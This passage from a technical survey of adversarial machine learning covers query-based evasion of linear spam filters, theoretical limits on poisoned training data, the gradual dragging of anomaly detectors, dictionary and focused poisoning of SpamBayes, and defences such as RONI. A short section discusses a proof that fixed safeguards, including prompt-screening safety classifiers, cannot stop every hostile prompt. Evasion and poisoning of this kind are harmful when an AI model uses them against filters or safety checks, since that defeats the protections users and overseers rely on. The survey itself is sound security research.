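MAC(c, a) = min a(x), over all x with c(x) = 0.

Lowd and Meek called the task of finding an accepted input with this cost the adversarial classifier reverse engineering (ACRE) problem. A class of classifiers is ACRE learnable if an attacker can always solve the problem with a number of queries polynomial in the number of features and the length of a description of the classifier and the two starting inputs. If that many queries always let the attacker get within a factor k of the lowest cost, the class is ACRE k-learnable. The attacker needs to find only one low-cost place to cross the decision boundary and doesn't have to map the rest.

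One proved result concerns linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the products and flag the input if the sum exceeds a threshold. Naive Bayes filters are of this type. If the features can take any real value and each unit of change to a feature carries a fixed penalty, then for any ε above zero the attacker can evade the classifier with a total penalty within a factor 1 + ε of the lowest possible.

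The attacker starts from the flagged input and changes its features to the accepted input's values, one at a time, until the classifier's answer changes. The last feature changed must affect the classification. The attacker then runs a binary search on that feature's value to find an input very close to the boundary. From there, the attacker moves each of the other features until the answer changes again. How far a feature has to move shows its weight relative to the first one. Greater precision requires few extra queries, because each one halves the remaining uncertainty.

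Once the attacker knows the weights, they return to the ideal input and change only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, since changing any other feature would cost more for the same effect. This assumes that the attacker can change a feature as far as necessary, which is rarely possible in a real message.

An email's words are usually treated as features with two values, present or absent, which are harder to analyse. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the answer is NP-complete. A word with a small weight matters only if some combination of the other words brings the score very close to the threshold, and finding such a combination is as hard as finding numbers in a list that add up to an exact total.

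But the attacker does not need to know this. If every change counts equally, a simple search finds a message that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes. It starts from the accepted message and treats every difference from the ideal message as a change. It undoes any change it can without the filter flagging the message, and replaces two changes with one wherever that works. It stops when neither step is possible.

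To see why this gives a factor of two, suppose the best disguise uses m changes, which together lower the score by the required amount u, and the search has stopped at a message with more than 2m changes. Undoing any one of the search's changes would get the message caught, so the rest lower the score by less than u. There are at least 2m of them, so some pair lowers it by less than u/m. At least one change in the best disguise lowers the score by u/m or more. The search could have replaced the pair with that change, so it would not have stopped. The full proof also covers changes that the two messages have in common.

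Lowd and Meek tried an improved version of this search on filters that they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. For each combination of filter and word list they ran it 1,000 times. These are the medians for runs in which the attack got started:

| Filter | Words the attacker could use | Changes to the message | Cost relative to the best disguise | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 from a dictionary | 23 | 1.14 | 261,000 |
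| Naive Bayes | The 1,000 most common | 34 | 1.11 | 25,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 from a dictionary | 10 | 1.17 | 119,000 |
| Maximum entropy | The 1,000 most common | 12 | 1.11 | 10,000 |

No disguise needed more than 1.5 times the minimum number of word changes, although the proved bound was twice the minimum. But in 16% of the runs with naive Bayes and 28% of those with maximum entropy, another way to train a linear filter, the search failed at the start because the attacker could not find a single word that changed the filter's answer.

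A polynomial number of queries can still mean sending a very large number of emails. The hardest run took about 6.5 million, and an operator might well notice far fewer. Lowd and Meek designed the search to be easy to analyse, and their separate work on "good word" attacks used knowledge of email to cut the number of queries considerably. The theorems also assume that the filter gives consistent answers and does not change during the search. Lowd and Meek left open how well the method would work on a filter that its owner retrains often.

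No such guarantee covers every classifier. A filter might accept only two messages, one that the attacker already has and another that the attacker would prefer. Each failed query rules out only one of the 2ⁿ possibilities, so the attacker can do little better than guess. A useful filter has to accept far more mail, but the example shows that the results for linear classifiers depend on linearity.

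### A proof about fixed safeguards

In June 2026 NIST announced a proof that no finite set of safeguards on an AI system is robust against every hostile prompt. The proof, in Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem to language models. Vassilev counts safety classifiers among the safeguards, so the claim would cover a classifier that screens prompts.

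Vassilev's theorem concerns a checker that verifies proofs, rather than a classifier. It exhibits a true statement about a forbidden prompt that the checker can never verify, namely that every program which outputs the prompt is longer than some number n of bits. A classifier can block the prompt without verifying this statement. For example, a filter that blocks every prompt lets no hostile prompt through, even though it cannot verify the statement either. The theorem therefore does not show that a hostile input evades every classifier, or estimate how many queries an attacker would need. Vassilev also recommends that defenders keep searching for new attacks and updating their safeguards, which is sensible whether or not the theorem supports it.

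### How much corruption a learner can tolerate

The best-known limit on learning from poisoned data comes from Kearns and Li's *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993). In their model, an algorithm receives random examples of an unknown rule and has to approximate it. Whatever distribution the examples come from, the algorithm must, with high probability, mislabel less than a share ε of the positive inputs and less than a share ε of the negative ones. Each example has a probability β of being malicious, in which case the attacker can replace it with anything. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the true rule, the distribution and the current state of the algorithm.

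Kearns and Li proved that no algorithm can succeed unless

β < ε / (1 + ε).

For ε = 0.1 the limit is 9.1%, and for ε = 0.01 it is just under 1%. More data or computing time cannot raise it.

The proof constructs two situations that look identical to the learner but require different answers. There are four messages, u, v, w and x, and two possible labelling rules. Both rules label v as spam and x as legitimate. Rule 1 labels u as spam and w as legitimate, and rule 2 swaps those two labels. Let ε = 0.1, and suppose that whichever of u and w belongs to a class makes up 10% of that class's genuine examples.

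If rule 1 is true, then out of every eleven examples labeled "spam", ten are genuine on average: nine copies of v and one of u. The attacker adds the eleventh, a copy of w labeled "spam". If rule 2 is true, the ten genuine examples are nine copies of v and one of w, and the attacker adds a copy of u. Either way, the learner receives nine copies of v, one of u and one of w. The attacker does the same with the examples labeled legitimate, so the learner cannot determine which rule is true, and a wrong choice mislabels 10% of the spam.

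In general, the trick works when the false copies are as common as the true ones, so β = (1 − β)ε, which gives the limit β = ε/(1 + ε). An attacker who controls a larger share can still use the trick by corrupting only part of it.

The theorem assumes little about the learner, only that it must choose from a set of rules containing two that disagree in this way. It assumes more about the attacker. Every malicious example in the proof has a false label, so the result does not apply directly to a spammer whose messages are all correctly marked as spam. The proof also uses a distribution chosen to make learning as hard as possible, so it limits what an algorithm can guarantee for every distribution. A particular filter on real mail may tolerate more than 9.1%. Later work on certified defences gives proven limits for a particular dataset or trained model instead.

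Keeping the malicious share below the limit does not guarantee safety either. Kearns and Li showed that choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples works if β is below ε/4 (2.5% for ε = 0.1) and there is enough data, but finding that rule can take impractically long. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* shows that closer to the limit, this strategy can need a number of examples proportional to 1/Δ², where Δ is the distance between β and the limit, so halving the distance can quadruple the data required.

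Angluin and Laird, cited by Kearns and Li, showed that some algorithms can learn even when almost half of the labels are wrong, if the errors are random. Learners that see only one class tolerate fewer malicious examples than the general limit allows. For rules that require several of n features to be present or absent together, an algorithm that trains only on positive examples can tolerate malicious data only if it makes up less than ε/(n − 1) of the examples. With 101 features and ε = 0.1, that is 0.1%, if the algorithm has to succeed about 99% of the time. This suggests that anomaly detectors may be especially easy to poison, because many train only on normal data.

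### Choosing which examples to corrupt

In Kearns and Li's main model, chance decides which examples the attacker can replace. An attacker who can edit a stored dataset has more freedom, because they can read all of it and then choose which examples to overwrite. Theorists call this stronger attack "nasty noise". Blanc, Huang and colleagues investigated how much difference the extra freedom makes in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025).

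The difference between the two attacks matters little with unlimited computing time, because a brute-force search can reach an error roughly proportional to the corrupt share of the data under either attack. Blanc and colleagues therefore studied algorithms that run in a reasonable time. They proved that the stronger attack is essentially no harder to resist if the algorithm has to work for every distribution, as in Kearns and Li's model. If an efficient algorithm can learn a class of rules under the weaker attack, then one can also learn it under the stronger attack at the same rate of corruption, with about 1% more error.

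The answer changes if the algorithm needs to work for only one known distribution. Assuming that a basic ingredient of modern cryptography exists, Blanc and colleagues constructed learning problems in which the tolerable share of corruptions is smaller, by an arbitrarily large factor, when the attacker chooses which examples to corrupt than when those examples are picked at random. Their construction uses contradictory examples, which are two copies of the same input with opposite labels. If an attacker can only replace random examples, contradictions reveal where the replacements were made, and an algorithm can use this information. For algorithms that ignore contradictory pairs, the gap between the two attacks shrinks to a factor of two.

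A defender who relies on a proof that a learner tolerates poisoning needs to know how the attacker can change the training data. A guarantee against people who submit random examples to a dataset may not hold against someone who can choose which examples to overwrite.

### Dragging an anomaly detector

Kearns and Li's bound applies to any learning algorithm. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues calculated exactly how many points an attacker needs to get an intrusion past one simple anomaly detector. The detector accepts any point within a fixed distance R of the mean of its training data, and it regularly retrains on all the points it has accepted. The attacker submits points that move the mean towards the intrusion until the intrusion is close enough to be accepted.

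The acceptance test limits the attacker, whose best move is to place a new point on the edge of the sphere, in the direction of the intrusion. Without the test, a single distant point could move the mean anywhere, which is also how one Byzantine client can defeat a federated server that simply averages updates.

Let Mᵢ be the number of points the attacker has added by the end of round i. The new points lie at distance R from the old mean, so the mean moves by R times their share of the total:

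R(Mᵢ − Mᵢ₋₁)/Mᵢ = R(1 − Mᵢ₋₁/Mᵢ).

In the simplest version the detector has no earlier data, so one point in the first round moves the mean by a full radius. After T rounds, the total shift D, measured in radii, is

D = T − Σ Mᵢ₋₁/Mᵢ, for i from 2 to T.

The attacker wants the sum to be small. If M is the total number of points, the T − 1 ratios multiply to 1/M, and positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are all equal. Each ratio should therefore be M^(−1/(T−1)), which gives

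D ≤ T − (T − 1)M^(−1/(T−1)),

and, solving for M,

M ≥ ((T − 1)/(T − D))^(T−1).

To move the mean three radii in five rounds, the attacker needs 16 points, and should double the running total each round: 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. In ten rounds the bound is 9.6 points, and as the number of rounds grows it approaches e^(D−1), or about 7.4. Using more rounds reduces the number of points needed because the sphere moves between rounds, which lets the attacker place each new batch further out. Adding too many points early makes the mean harder to move later, because they all stay in the average.

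The numbers are tiny because the detector starts with no data of its own. If it already has N honest points, the bound becomes

M ≥ N(e^D − 1).

Kloft and Laskov prove a limit on how far an attacker can shift the mean by adding M points, one per round, to N earlier ones. Each added point moves the mean by at most one radius divided by the number of points so far, so the total shift in radii is at most 1/(N+1) + 1/(N+2) + … + 1/(N+M), which is no more than ln(1 + M/N). With 1,000 earlier points, a shift of three radii takes about 19,100 attack points.

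The effort an attack requires grows exponentially with the distance. This bound should usually be conservative, because it assumes the attacker supplies every new point and knows the detector's state. But it also assumes the detector never discards old points, which favours the defender.

### What forgetting costs

Many detectors keep a fixed number of points, n, and discard one whenever a new one arrives, so that they can keep up with legitimate changes. *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) showed that this removes the exponential protection. If the detector effectively discards a point at the current mean each time, every attack point moves the mean by 1/n of a radius, so i attack points move it by i/n of a radius.

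| Shift, in radii | Points needed if the detector starts with 1,000 and keeps everything | Points needed with a window of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,700 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 6,400 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 19,100 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 147,400 | 5,000 |

Discarding a random point gives the same result on average. Kloft and Laskov simulated a detector that discards the old point nearest to the new one, which should preserve a variety of honest data. With a window of 100 points, the shift still grew in proportion to the number of attack points, and with many features the mean moved even faster than under the simpler rule. A larger window slows the attack.

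### What honest traffic changes

Kloft and Laskov then allowed honest traffic to arrive during the attack. Suppose each new point comes from the attacker with probability ν and is otherwise honest, and that honest points are centred on the original mean. When the mean has shifted by D radii, an attack point pushes it 1/n further and an honest point pulls it back by D/n on average. The expected shift after the next point is therefore

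D + [ν − (1 − ν)D]/n.

The mean stops moving when the push and the pull balance, at

D = ν/(1 − ν).

If the attacker supplies 5% of the traffic, the expected shift cannot exceed 0.053 radii, however long the attack lasts. At 20% the limit is 0.25 radii, and at 50% it is one radius. An intrusion that lies further outside the sphere than this limit stays outside on average, and with a large window the actual shift stays close to the average. Conversely, to cause a shift of D radii, the attacker must supply at least D/(1 + D) of the traffic. This bound has the same form as Kearns and Li's because in both cases the attacker's share has to balance an effect of the honest data.

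An attacker who supplies all the traffic can move a forgetful detector as far as they like at a steady rate, but one who supplies a small share can soon move it no further. The attacker's share of the traffic therefore matters more than the number of points they can send.

This guarantee depends on the detector accepting all the honest points after the sphere has moved. By the formula, an attacker with 75% of the traffic could shift the mean by three radii. But the honest points all lie within one radius of the original mean, so by then the detector would reject them all, and nothing would pull the mean back. The assumption starts to fail well before this, and the attack speeds up as the detector rejects more honest traffic.

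Kloft and Laskov therefore added a limit on false alarms. If the detector rejects more than a share α of honest points, the operator resets it to a safe earlier state. The expected shift then stays below

[ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)],

provided that honest traffic is spread symmetrically along the direction of the attack. With ν = 5% and α = 1%, the limit rises only from 0.053 to 0.063 radii. The attacker's gain therefore stays bounded if some of the traffic is always honest and the operator enforces the limit on false alarms. To enforce it, the operator has to know which alarms are false, so someone has to check them and still have a clean copy of the detector to go back to.

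## Experiments on spam filters

Attacks on spam filters are convenient to test in a laboratory because several popular filters are free to download and spam is easy to collect. Legitimate mail is harder to get, since few people want to publish theirs. Researchers therefore tested their attacks on very different collections of mail, and the results often depended on the collection.

### Adding words without feedback

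A spammer can add innocent words to a message to try to evade a filter that counts words, but without feedback from the filter, the spammer has to guess which words it treats as innocent. Graham-Cumming's 2006 article in the trade magazine *Virus Bulletin*, *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, describes a test he presented at MIT in 2004. He added random words to a short spam and ran the variants through POPFile, his own open-source filter. Only 0.04% of them got through.

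Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, got a different result the same year. They trained two open-source filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, on 3,000 spams and 3,000 legitimate messages from public archives. Their attack used no feedback and added between 10 and 400 random words to a three-line spam advertising a spyware remover, which both filters caught easily in its original form. For each number of words, they made 1,000 variants with words from a dictionary and 1,000 with words from a list of common English words.

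CRM114 caught every variant. SpamBayes, which can also answer "unsure", labelled them like this:

| Words added | Dictionary words: spam / unsure / legitimate | Common words: spam / unsure / legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 937 / 63 / 0 | 772 / 228 / 0 |
| 50 | 484 / 516 / 0 | 16 / 984 / 0 |
| 100 | 22 / 978 / 0 | 0 / 57 / 943 |
| 200 | 0 / 731 / 269 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |
| 400 | 0 / 142 / 858 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |

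The attack needed about a quarter as many common words as dictionary words. Training SpamBayes on the original spam helped only a little. With 100 common words added, 735 variants still passed as legitimate. Graham-Cumming later wrote that 50 common words were enough to get a spam past SpamBayes, but with 50 words SpamBayes rated nearly all the variants "unsure". Some mail programs put unsure messages in a separate folder, so they may not reach the inbox.

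These results surprised the SpamBayes developers, and one of them tried to reproduce them. Meyer (2004) raised several objections to the design in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, a discussion on the developers' mailing list. The spam and the legitimate mail came from different sources, so a filter could partly learn to tell the sources apart. The test spam had only two header lines, although SpamBayes also uses headers as evidence. Wittel and Wu had also removed "spammy" words from their list of common words, which helped the attacker.

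Meyer first trained SpamBayes on public archives like theirs, and it did even worse. Adding 25 common words to a spam message got 39 of 1,000 variants labelled legitimate, and adding 200 words got 986 through. But when Meyer trained the filter on personal mail instead, no variant was labelled legitimate, even with 400 words. With 200 words, SpamBayes labelled 387 variants spam and 613 unsure. When Meyer trained it only on messages it had misclassified or labelled unsure, it labelled 823 of them spam. Meyer used only one person's mail and one test spam, but the results suggest that the public archives made SpamBayes look much weaker than it was for a real user.

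### Finding good words by experiment

In his second experiment of 2004, Graham-Cumming gave the attacker feedback. He sent one user 10,000 copies of a short spam, each with different random words. Every copy contained a web bug, a remote image that alerts the sender when someone opens the message. He then trained a second Bayesian filter on the words in these messages, using the web bugs to tell which copies had got through. The second filter identified a small set of words that would get a spam past the first.

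The words included "Berkshire" and "Marriott". In *spam classification breaker*, a Python mailing list discussion, Peters (2004) guessed that Graham-Cumming had been to a conference in Berkshire and stayed at the Marriott. Such words are useless against anyone else, so the spammer has to repeat the experiment for each recipient, which would take ten billion test messages for a million recipients. A user can also prevent the attack by turning off remote images.

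A spammer might find personal words more easily on the web. In the same discussion, Graham-Cumming (2004) replied that he had looked at the uncommon words on pages near his own email address, and about 40% of them were pure "ham", the developers' word for legitimate mail. This was less effective than the web bugs but needed no feedback. Peters had very occasionally seen spammers do something similar by replying to a person's mailing list post and quoting it in full. Such a message will probably get through the filter, but someone who opens it expecting a real reply is more likely to be annoyed than to buy anything.

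In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how much feedback helps an attacker. They trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that users had labelled, using naive Bayes for one and maximum entropy for the other, the same methods as in their work on reverse engineering. They set both filters to block 10% of the legitimate mail in their test set, a high rate that they attributed partly to users' labelling mistakes.

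Both filters are linear, so Lowd and Meek could rescale the word weights to put the median blocked spam exactly 1 above the threshold. A word with a weight of −0.01 then provides 1% of what that spam needs to get through, and any list of words whose weights add up to −1 is enough to get half of the blocked spam past the filter. The table gives the number of words this takes, using the best source of words for each filter where there was a choice:

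| How the attacker chooses words | Queries to the filter | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | None | Does not work | Does not work |
| The most frequent words in ordinary English | None | 898 | 845 |
| Words much more frequent in ordinary English than in spam | None | 112 | 149 |
| The first good words that a search finds | 3,083 and 4,262 | 59 | 20 |
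| The best words that a longer search finds | 61,982 and 68,987 | 29 | 9 |

Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because by 2004 so many spammers were doing it that an unusual word was more likely to come from spam than from legitimate mail.

The figures of 112 and 149 words make the attack look slightly easier than it is, because an attacker without feedback would not know which list of words to use. The first figure comes from comparing spam with Reuters news articles, and the second from comparing it with posts on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. The Reuters words worked best against naive Bayes but worst against maximum entropy, where the attack needed 735 of them.

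The search begins much like the one in their reverse-engineering work. The attacker turns a legitimate message into spam one word at a time and stops as soon as the filter labels it spam, which leaves the message just over the threshold. The attacker then adds each dictionary word to this message separately, and any word that makes the filter accept it is a good word. In the longer search, the attacker also finds words that turn a barely legitimate message into spam, and uses them to rank the good words by strength.

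The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes, missing 31% fewer spams, but an attacker with feedback could beat it with far fewer words. Its most negative weight was −0.63, compared with −0.13 for naive Bayes, so one word could provide almost two-thirds of the score reduction that the median spam needed to pass. Lowd and Meek retrained the maximum entropy filter with a stronger penalty on large weights. This raised the number of words needed by 60% to 100%, but the filter was still easier to attack than naive Bayes.

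Sending test messages is more worthwhile for an attacker when the filter protects more people. Lowd and Meek considered it reasonable to send 100,000 test messages to get ten million spams delivered, but thought that even 10,000 might be too many for a filter with 1,000 accounts.

### Retraining as a defence

Lowd and Meek found only one effective defence, frequent retraining. They altered the spam in half of their 10,000 test messages by adding good words, retrained the filters with these messages included, and then attacked the other half. They duplicated the new messages to give them extra weight.

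Before retraining, the attacks made naive Bayes block 63% to 87% less spam and maximum entropy block over 99% less. After retraining, each filter blocked almost exactly as much of the altered spam as it had originally blocked of the ordinary spam.

The spammer drew words from the same list of 1,000 before and after the retraining, which made the test easier for the defender. Lowd and Meek assumed that an operator can retrain faster than spammers can find new words, but called this a hope. They also considered giving random wrong answers to the attacker's queries, but an attacker can repeat each query and average the answers.

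Retraining makes the filter treat the added words as signs of spam, but legitimate messages contain those words too. Wittel and Wu noted the need to study how retraining on such spam affects false positives, and another group had already begun to do so.

### Turning good words bad

Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004), in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, imagined spammers who add common words to all their spam so that filters learn to distrust those words. They used the same linguistics mailing list and 481 spams as Dalvi and colleagues. They added 102 words, chosen at random from the 1,000 most common in English, to every spam, then trained and tested a naive Bayes filter on the resulting messages.

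The filter caught slightly more spam than before, but its precision, the share of blocked messages that were spam, fell from 85% to 67%. That means it blocked roughly 235 of the 2,412 legitimate messages, up from about 87. A version that ignored uninformative words did better, but its precision also fell, from 94% to 84%.

Stern and colleagues did not consider the attack an immediate danger, because spammers had little reason to carry it out. Each spammer would do better to leave out the common words and let the others poison the filters, so the attack would require all the biggest spammers to cooperate. Filters that had already learned from a lot of clean mail would also change slowly. The developers of the SpamAssassin filter nevertheless said in a September 2004 presentation that the attack "does work", provided that users train their filters on the spam.

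### How one email changes a word's score

Four years later a group at Berkeley showed that an attacker could do this alone, with a small share of the messages. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, which people had downloaded more than 700,000 times. SpamBayes gives each word w a score between 0 (legitimate) and 1 (spam):

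P(w) = a / (a + b).

Here a is the fraction of spam messages in the training data that contain the word, and b is the same fraction for legitimate messages.

Suppose the training data has 5,000 messages of each kind, and a word occurs in 10 legitimate messages and 1 spam. Its score is 1/11, or 0.09, so it is good evidence that a message is legitimate. An attacker now sends 101 emails that contain the word, and the filter trains on them as spam. The word now occurs in 102 of 5,101 spams, so the score becomes

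(102/5,101) / (102/5,101 + 10/5,000) = 0.91.

The same word is now strong evidence of spam. A word that occurs in 500 legitimate messages and 50 spams also starts at 0.09, but the same 101 emails raise it only to 0.23, which is still evidence of legitimate mail. A word that was ten times as common in legitimate mail as in spam passes 0.5 only if fewer than about 110 of the 5,000 legitimate messages contain it. The attack is therefore most effective on rarer words, such as names and technical terms, which are often a filter's best evidence that a message is legitimate.

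SpamBayes then smooths the scores, so that it does not rely too much on a word it has seen only a few times:

f(w) = [s·x + N(w)·P(w)] / [s + N(w)],

where N(w) is the number of training messages that contain the word, x is a starting guess and s is the weight given to the guess. If x is 0.5 and s is 1, a word that has occurred in a single spam gets 0.75 instead of 1. Smoothing barely slows the attack, because the attack emails themselves increase N(w).

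SpamBayes scores a message by combining the scores of up to 150 of its words, choosing those furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. By default, it labels the message legitimate if the score is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and unsure if it is in between.

### The dictionary attack

Nelson and colleagues assumed that an organisation trains SpamBayes on all its users' mail and retrains it regularly, perhaps every week. They also assumed that the attacker can write anything in the body of an email but has little control over the headers, and that the filter always learns the attack emails as spam.

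In SpamBayes, adding a word to an attack email does not affect the scores of other words, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message that contains it. Extra words therefore cannot hurt the attacker, so the best attack for someone who knows nothing about the victim's mail is to include every word that might appear in it. An attacker can approximate this by sending a whole dictionary.

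Nelson and colleagues tried this with a dictionary of 98,568 English words and with the 90,000 most common words from Usenet. As an upper limit, they also simulated an attacker who could include every possible word. Their mail came from a collection of 92,189 messages from the 2005 Text Retrieval Conference, whose legitimate messages came largely from the energy company Enron. They drew 10,000 messages, half of them spam, divided them into ten parts, and tested on each part after training on the other nine.

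With 101 attack emails, or 1% of the training data, the Usenet list caused SpamBayes to misclassify 36% of legitimate messages. The researchers judged that most users would gain nothing from the filter at that point. The Usenet list did more damage than the dictionary because it also contained slang and common misspellings. The attacks had almost no effect on how the filter classified spam.

The 1% figure understates the attack's size because it counts messages and ignores their length. Nelson and colleagues point out that at 2%, the attack emails with Usenet words contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, so the attacker supplied 86% of the words in the training data. They argue that people notice the number of messages more than the number of words, which is probably true of someone looking at an inbox. But a program can easily measure an email's length, and few legitimate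 senders write messages with 90,000 different words.

### The focused attack

An attacker may instead want to block one particular email. In an example from Nelson and colleagues, a company bidding for a contract wants to stop the customer from receiving a rival's bid. The company sends the customer spam containing the rival's name, its products and its employees' names. These emails can be much shorter than a dictionary, because they need to affect only one message.

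Nelson and colleagues chose 20 legitimate emails as targets and simulated an attacker who guesses each word of the target with a fixed probability. They trained SpamBayes on 5,000 ordinary messages and 300 attack emails. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words, the filter reclassified 60% of the targets as spam or unsure. A well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time.

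The paper gives 300 emails as 16% of the original training data, but 300 is 6% of 5,000. The attack therefore needs a smaller share of the messages than the paper suggests, though still a much larger share than the dictionary attack.

A partial guess is enough because the spam scores of guessed words rise much more than those of the other words fall. Suppose a word occurs in 10 of the 2,500 legitimate messages and 1 of the 2,500 spam messages. If all 300 attack emails contain it, its score rises from 0.09 to 0.96. If none do, its score falls only to 0.08, because the filter has now seen more spam without it.

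The results with fewer attack emails are less certain. In the paper, 100 emails from an attacker who guessed half the words changed the answer for 32% of the targets. A month later, Barreno's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2008), reported nearly 100% for what seems to be the same attack. Barreno had rerun the experiments with some changes, including attack emails whose headers correctly described the format of the message body. Incorrect headers might have prevented SpamBayes from reading some of the attack emails properly the first time, but the thesis does not explain the difference in results. It also repeats the 16% figure.

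In *Misleading Learners* (2009), Nelson and colleagues added a third attack, which gets spam delivered to the inbox. They had suggested in 2008 that attackers could do this if the filter was trained on some attack emails labeled as legitimate.

### Two defences

Nelson and colleagues tested two defences. The first, reject on negative impact (RONI), tests each new email for harmful effects before the filter learns from it. The defender trains one small filter on 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new email, then compares how well they classify 50 other messages. The defender repeats this five times with different messages and rejects the email if adding it worsens classification too much on average.

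RONI rejected every dictionary email and none of the 120 ordinary spams. Each dictionary email caused the small filter to misclassify at least 6.8 more legitimate messages on average, while no ordinary spam caused more than 4.4 extra mistakes. Both effects are large, since only about 25 of the 50 test messages are legitimate. One email strongly influences a filter trained on 20 messages, so even harmless spam can look damaging. The test was also preliminary, and an attacker who knew about RONI might try to evade it by dividing the dictionary among many shorter emails.

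RONI could not distinguish focused attack emails from ordinary spam. It measures how much training on an email worsens the filter's classification of messages the defender already has, but a focused attack aims to make the filter misclassify a message that has not arrived yet. The defender could detect the attack only by testing on messages similar to the target, which would require guessing what the attacker wants to block.

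The second defence moves the thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of spam as well as those of legitimate mail, so spam may still score higher than legitimate mail even when both score too high. The defender trains on half of the data and scores the other half, then looks at the errors that each possible threshold t would cause:

g(t) = spam below t / (spam below t + legitimate messages above t).

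Here g is the share of errors that are missed spam. The defender sets the lower threshold where g is 5% and the upper one where g is 95%, or uses 10% and 90% for a narrower "unsure" range.

With these thresholds, SpamBayes never labelled a legitimate message as spam during a dictionary attack and was unsure about only a moderate number. But it was also unsure about almost all the spam, even when the attacker controlled only 1% of the messages. Nelson and colleagues list this defense among their "successful defenses" in the conclusion, although they say earlier that it failed to separate spam from legitimate mail adequately. A user whose mail program leaves unsure messages in the inbox would see nearly all the spam, which is the aim of an attacker who wants people to give up on the filter.

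### Did poisoning matter in practice?

People who ran or sold spam filters had been arguing since 2002 about "Bayesian poisoning", a phrase they used for both evasion and poisoning. Graham-Cumming noticed that their opinions matched their commercial interests. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filter, said adding innocent words worked, while Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, said it had little effect. In *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) likewise reported that the spammers' tricks were not working and that his own filter still caught over 99.7% of spam.

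In *Virus Bulletin*, Graham-Cumming reviewed the experiments published up to early 2006 and added one of his own. He trained a filter that learned from every message it classified, then sent it spams that each contained a single made-up word. These were meant to fill the filter's records with so many different spam words that each real one would count for less. After 341,700 of these messages, the filter's detection rate had fallen from 99.8% to just under 97%. The attacker got 101 extra spams delivered, about one for every 3,400 messages sent. He concluded that poisoning was real "but either impractical or defeatable".

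Five months later he helped to describe an attack on his own filter that took much less effort. Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, exploited POPFile's counting of every repetition of a word. For one user, the word "one" was almost neutral, with a probability of 0.536 for legitimate mail and 0.464 for spam. Each "one" in a message therefore multiplied the odds that it was legitimate by 1.15, and a thousand multiplied them by about 10⁶². This changed POPFile's classification of a message from almost certainly spam to almost certainly legitimate. Guillion and Graham-Cumming estimated that a random common word would work 50% to 80% of the time.

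Correcting these mistakes then poisoned the filter. Guillion and Graham-Cumming sent three such spams, which repeated "thanks", "next" and "end", and marked them as spam in POPFile. POPFile then blocked a friendly email that contained all three words. They had chosen the words to match that email, but a spammer who sent hundreds of messages could hit many common words by chance. The attack was easy to stop, for example by limiting how often a word counts in one message. SpamBayes was not vulnerable because it counts each word only once per message.

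*Scalable Centralized Bayesian Spam Mitigation with Bogofilter* (Blosser and Josephsen, 2004) describes a working mail system that used the open-source filter Bogofilter for more than 2,000 accounts at an alliance of American hospitals. Spam with added word lists often arrived, but the filter still blocked 98% to 99% of spam for over a year. Users reported only two legitimate business messages that it had blocked.

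This is better evidence that the filter resists evasion than that it resists poisoning. Blosser and Josephsen trained the filter mainly on spam that had reached users, so it never learned from most of the poisoned messages it blocked. They also suspected that some users did not notice when it blocked mail they had asked for, so the two complaints may understate the number of errors.

Justin Mason, who had worked with Stern on the 2004 experiment, was unimpressed by the Berkeley paper when it appeared in April 2008. In *interesting paper*, a message to the SpamBayes mailing list, he said he had not seen spammers use such attacks in the four years since the experiment (Mason, 2008). He also wondered how large the attack emails had to be, and suggested limiting the number of words that a filter learns from each message, so that a dictionary attack would need many more emails. If SpamBayes learned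 only 1,000 words per message, for example, the attacker would need about 100 emails to cover the dictionary once. But Mason thought RONI might be worth adding. Van Gasse (2008), a SpamBayes user, replied that he already did something similar by intuition when he trained the filter by hand.

The Berkeley group had answers to some of these doubts. Nelson and colleagues argued that if an organisation retrains its filter only on the filter's mistakes, an attacker may be able to write emails that both get past the filter and poison it. Barreno thought that only the most sophisticated users could tell whether a spam email would damage their filter. The group had also proposed a different attacker from the one Mason was looking for: a company trying to suppress a rival's bid. Such a company has more to gain than ordinary spammers, who, as Stern and colleagues had pointed out, gain little from making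 a filter block legitimate mail. It needs to send only a few hundred short messages to one organisation, and it succeeds only if nobody notices. The lack of sightings is therefore good evidence that spammers were not using dictionary attacks on a large scale, but weak evidence about focused attacks.

### Later filters

A test on another filter supports the idea that focused attacks can be small. In *Reverse Bayesian poisoning* (2017), Jonker, Mauw and Schmitz tried to make Bogofilter block emails from Helios, an online voting system that emails voters their passwords. They made 50 attack emails of 115 words each by mixing words from Helios's standard messages with words from ordinary spam. After each one, they checked how the filter scored 12 genuine Helios emails from four invented elections.

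With a filter trained on 11,000 messages, the spam scores of genuine emails rose sharply after a few attack emails. Even with a filter trained on the researchers' full collection of Enron mail, fewer than 50 attack emails were sometimes enough to push a genuine email over Bogofilter's spam threshold of 99%. Limiting the length of training messages would not stop this attack, because the attack emails were as short as the genuine ones.

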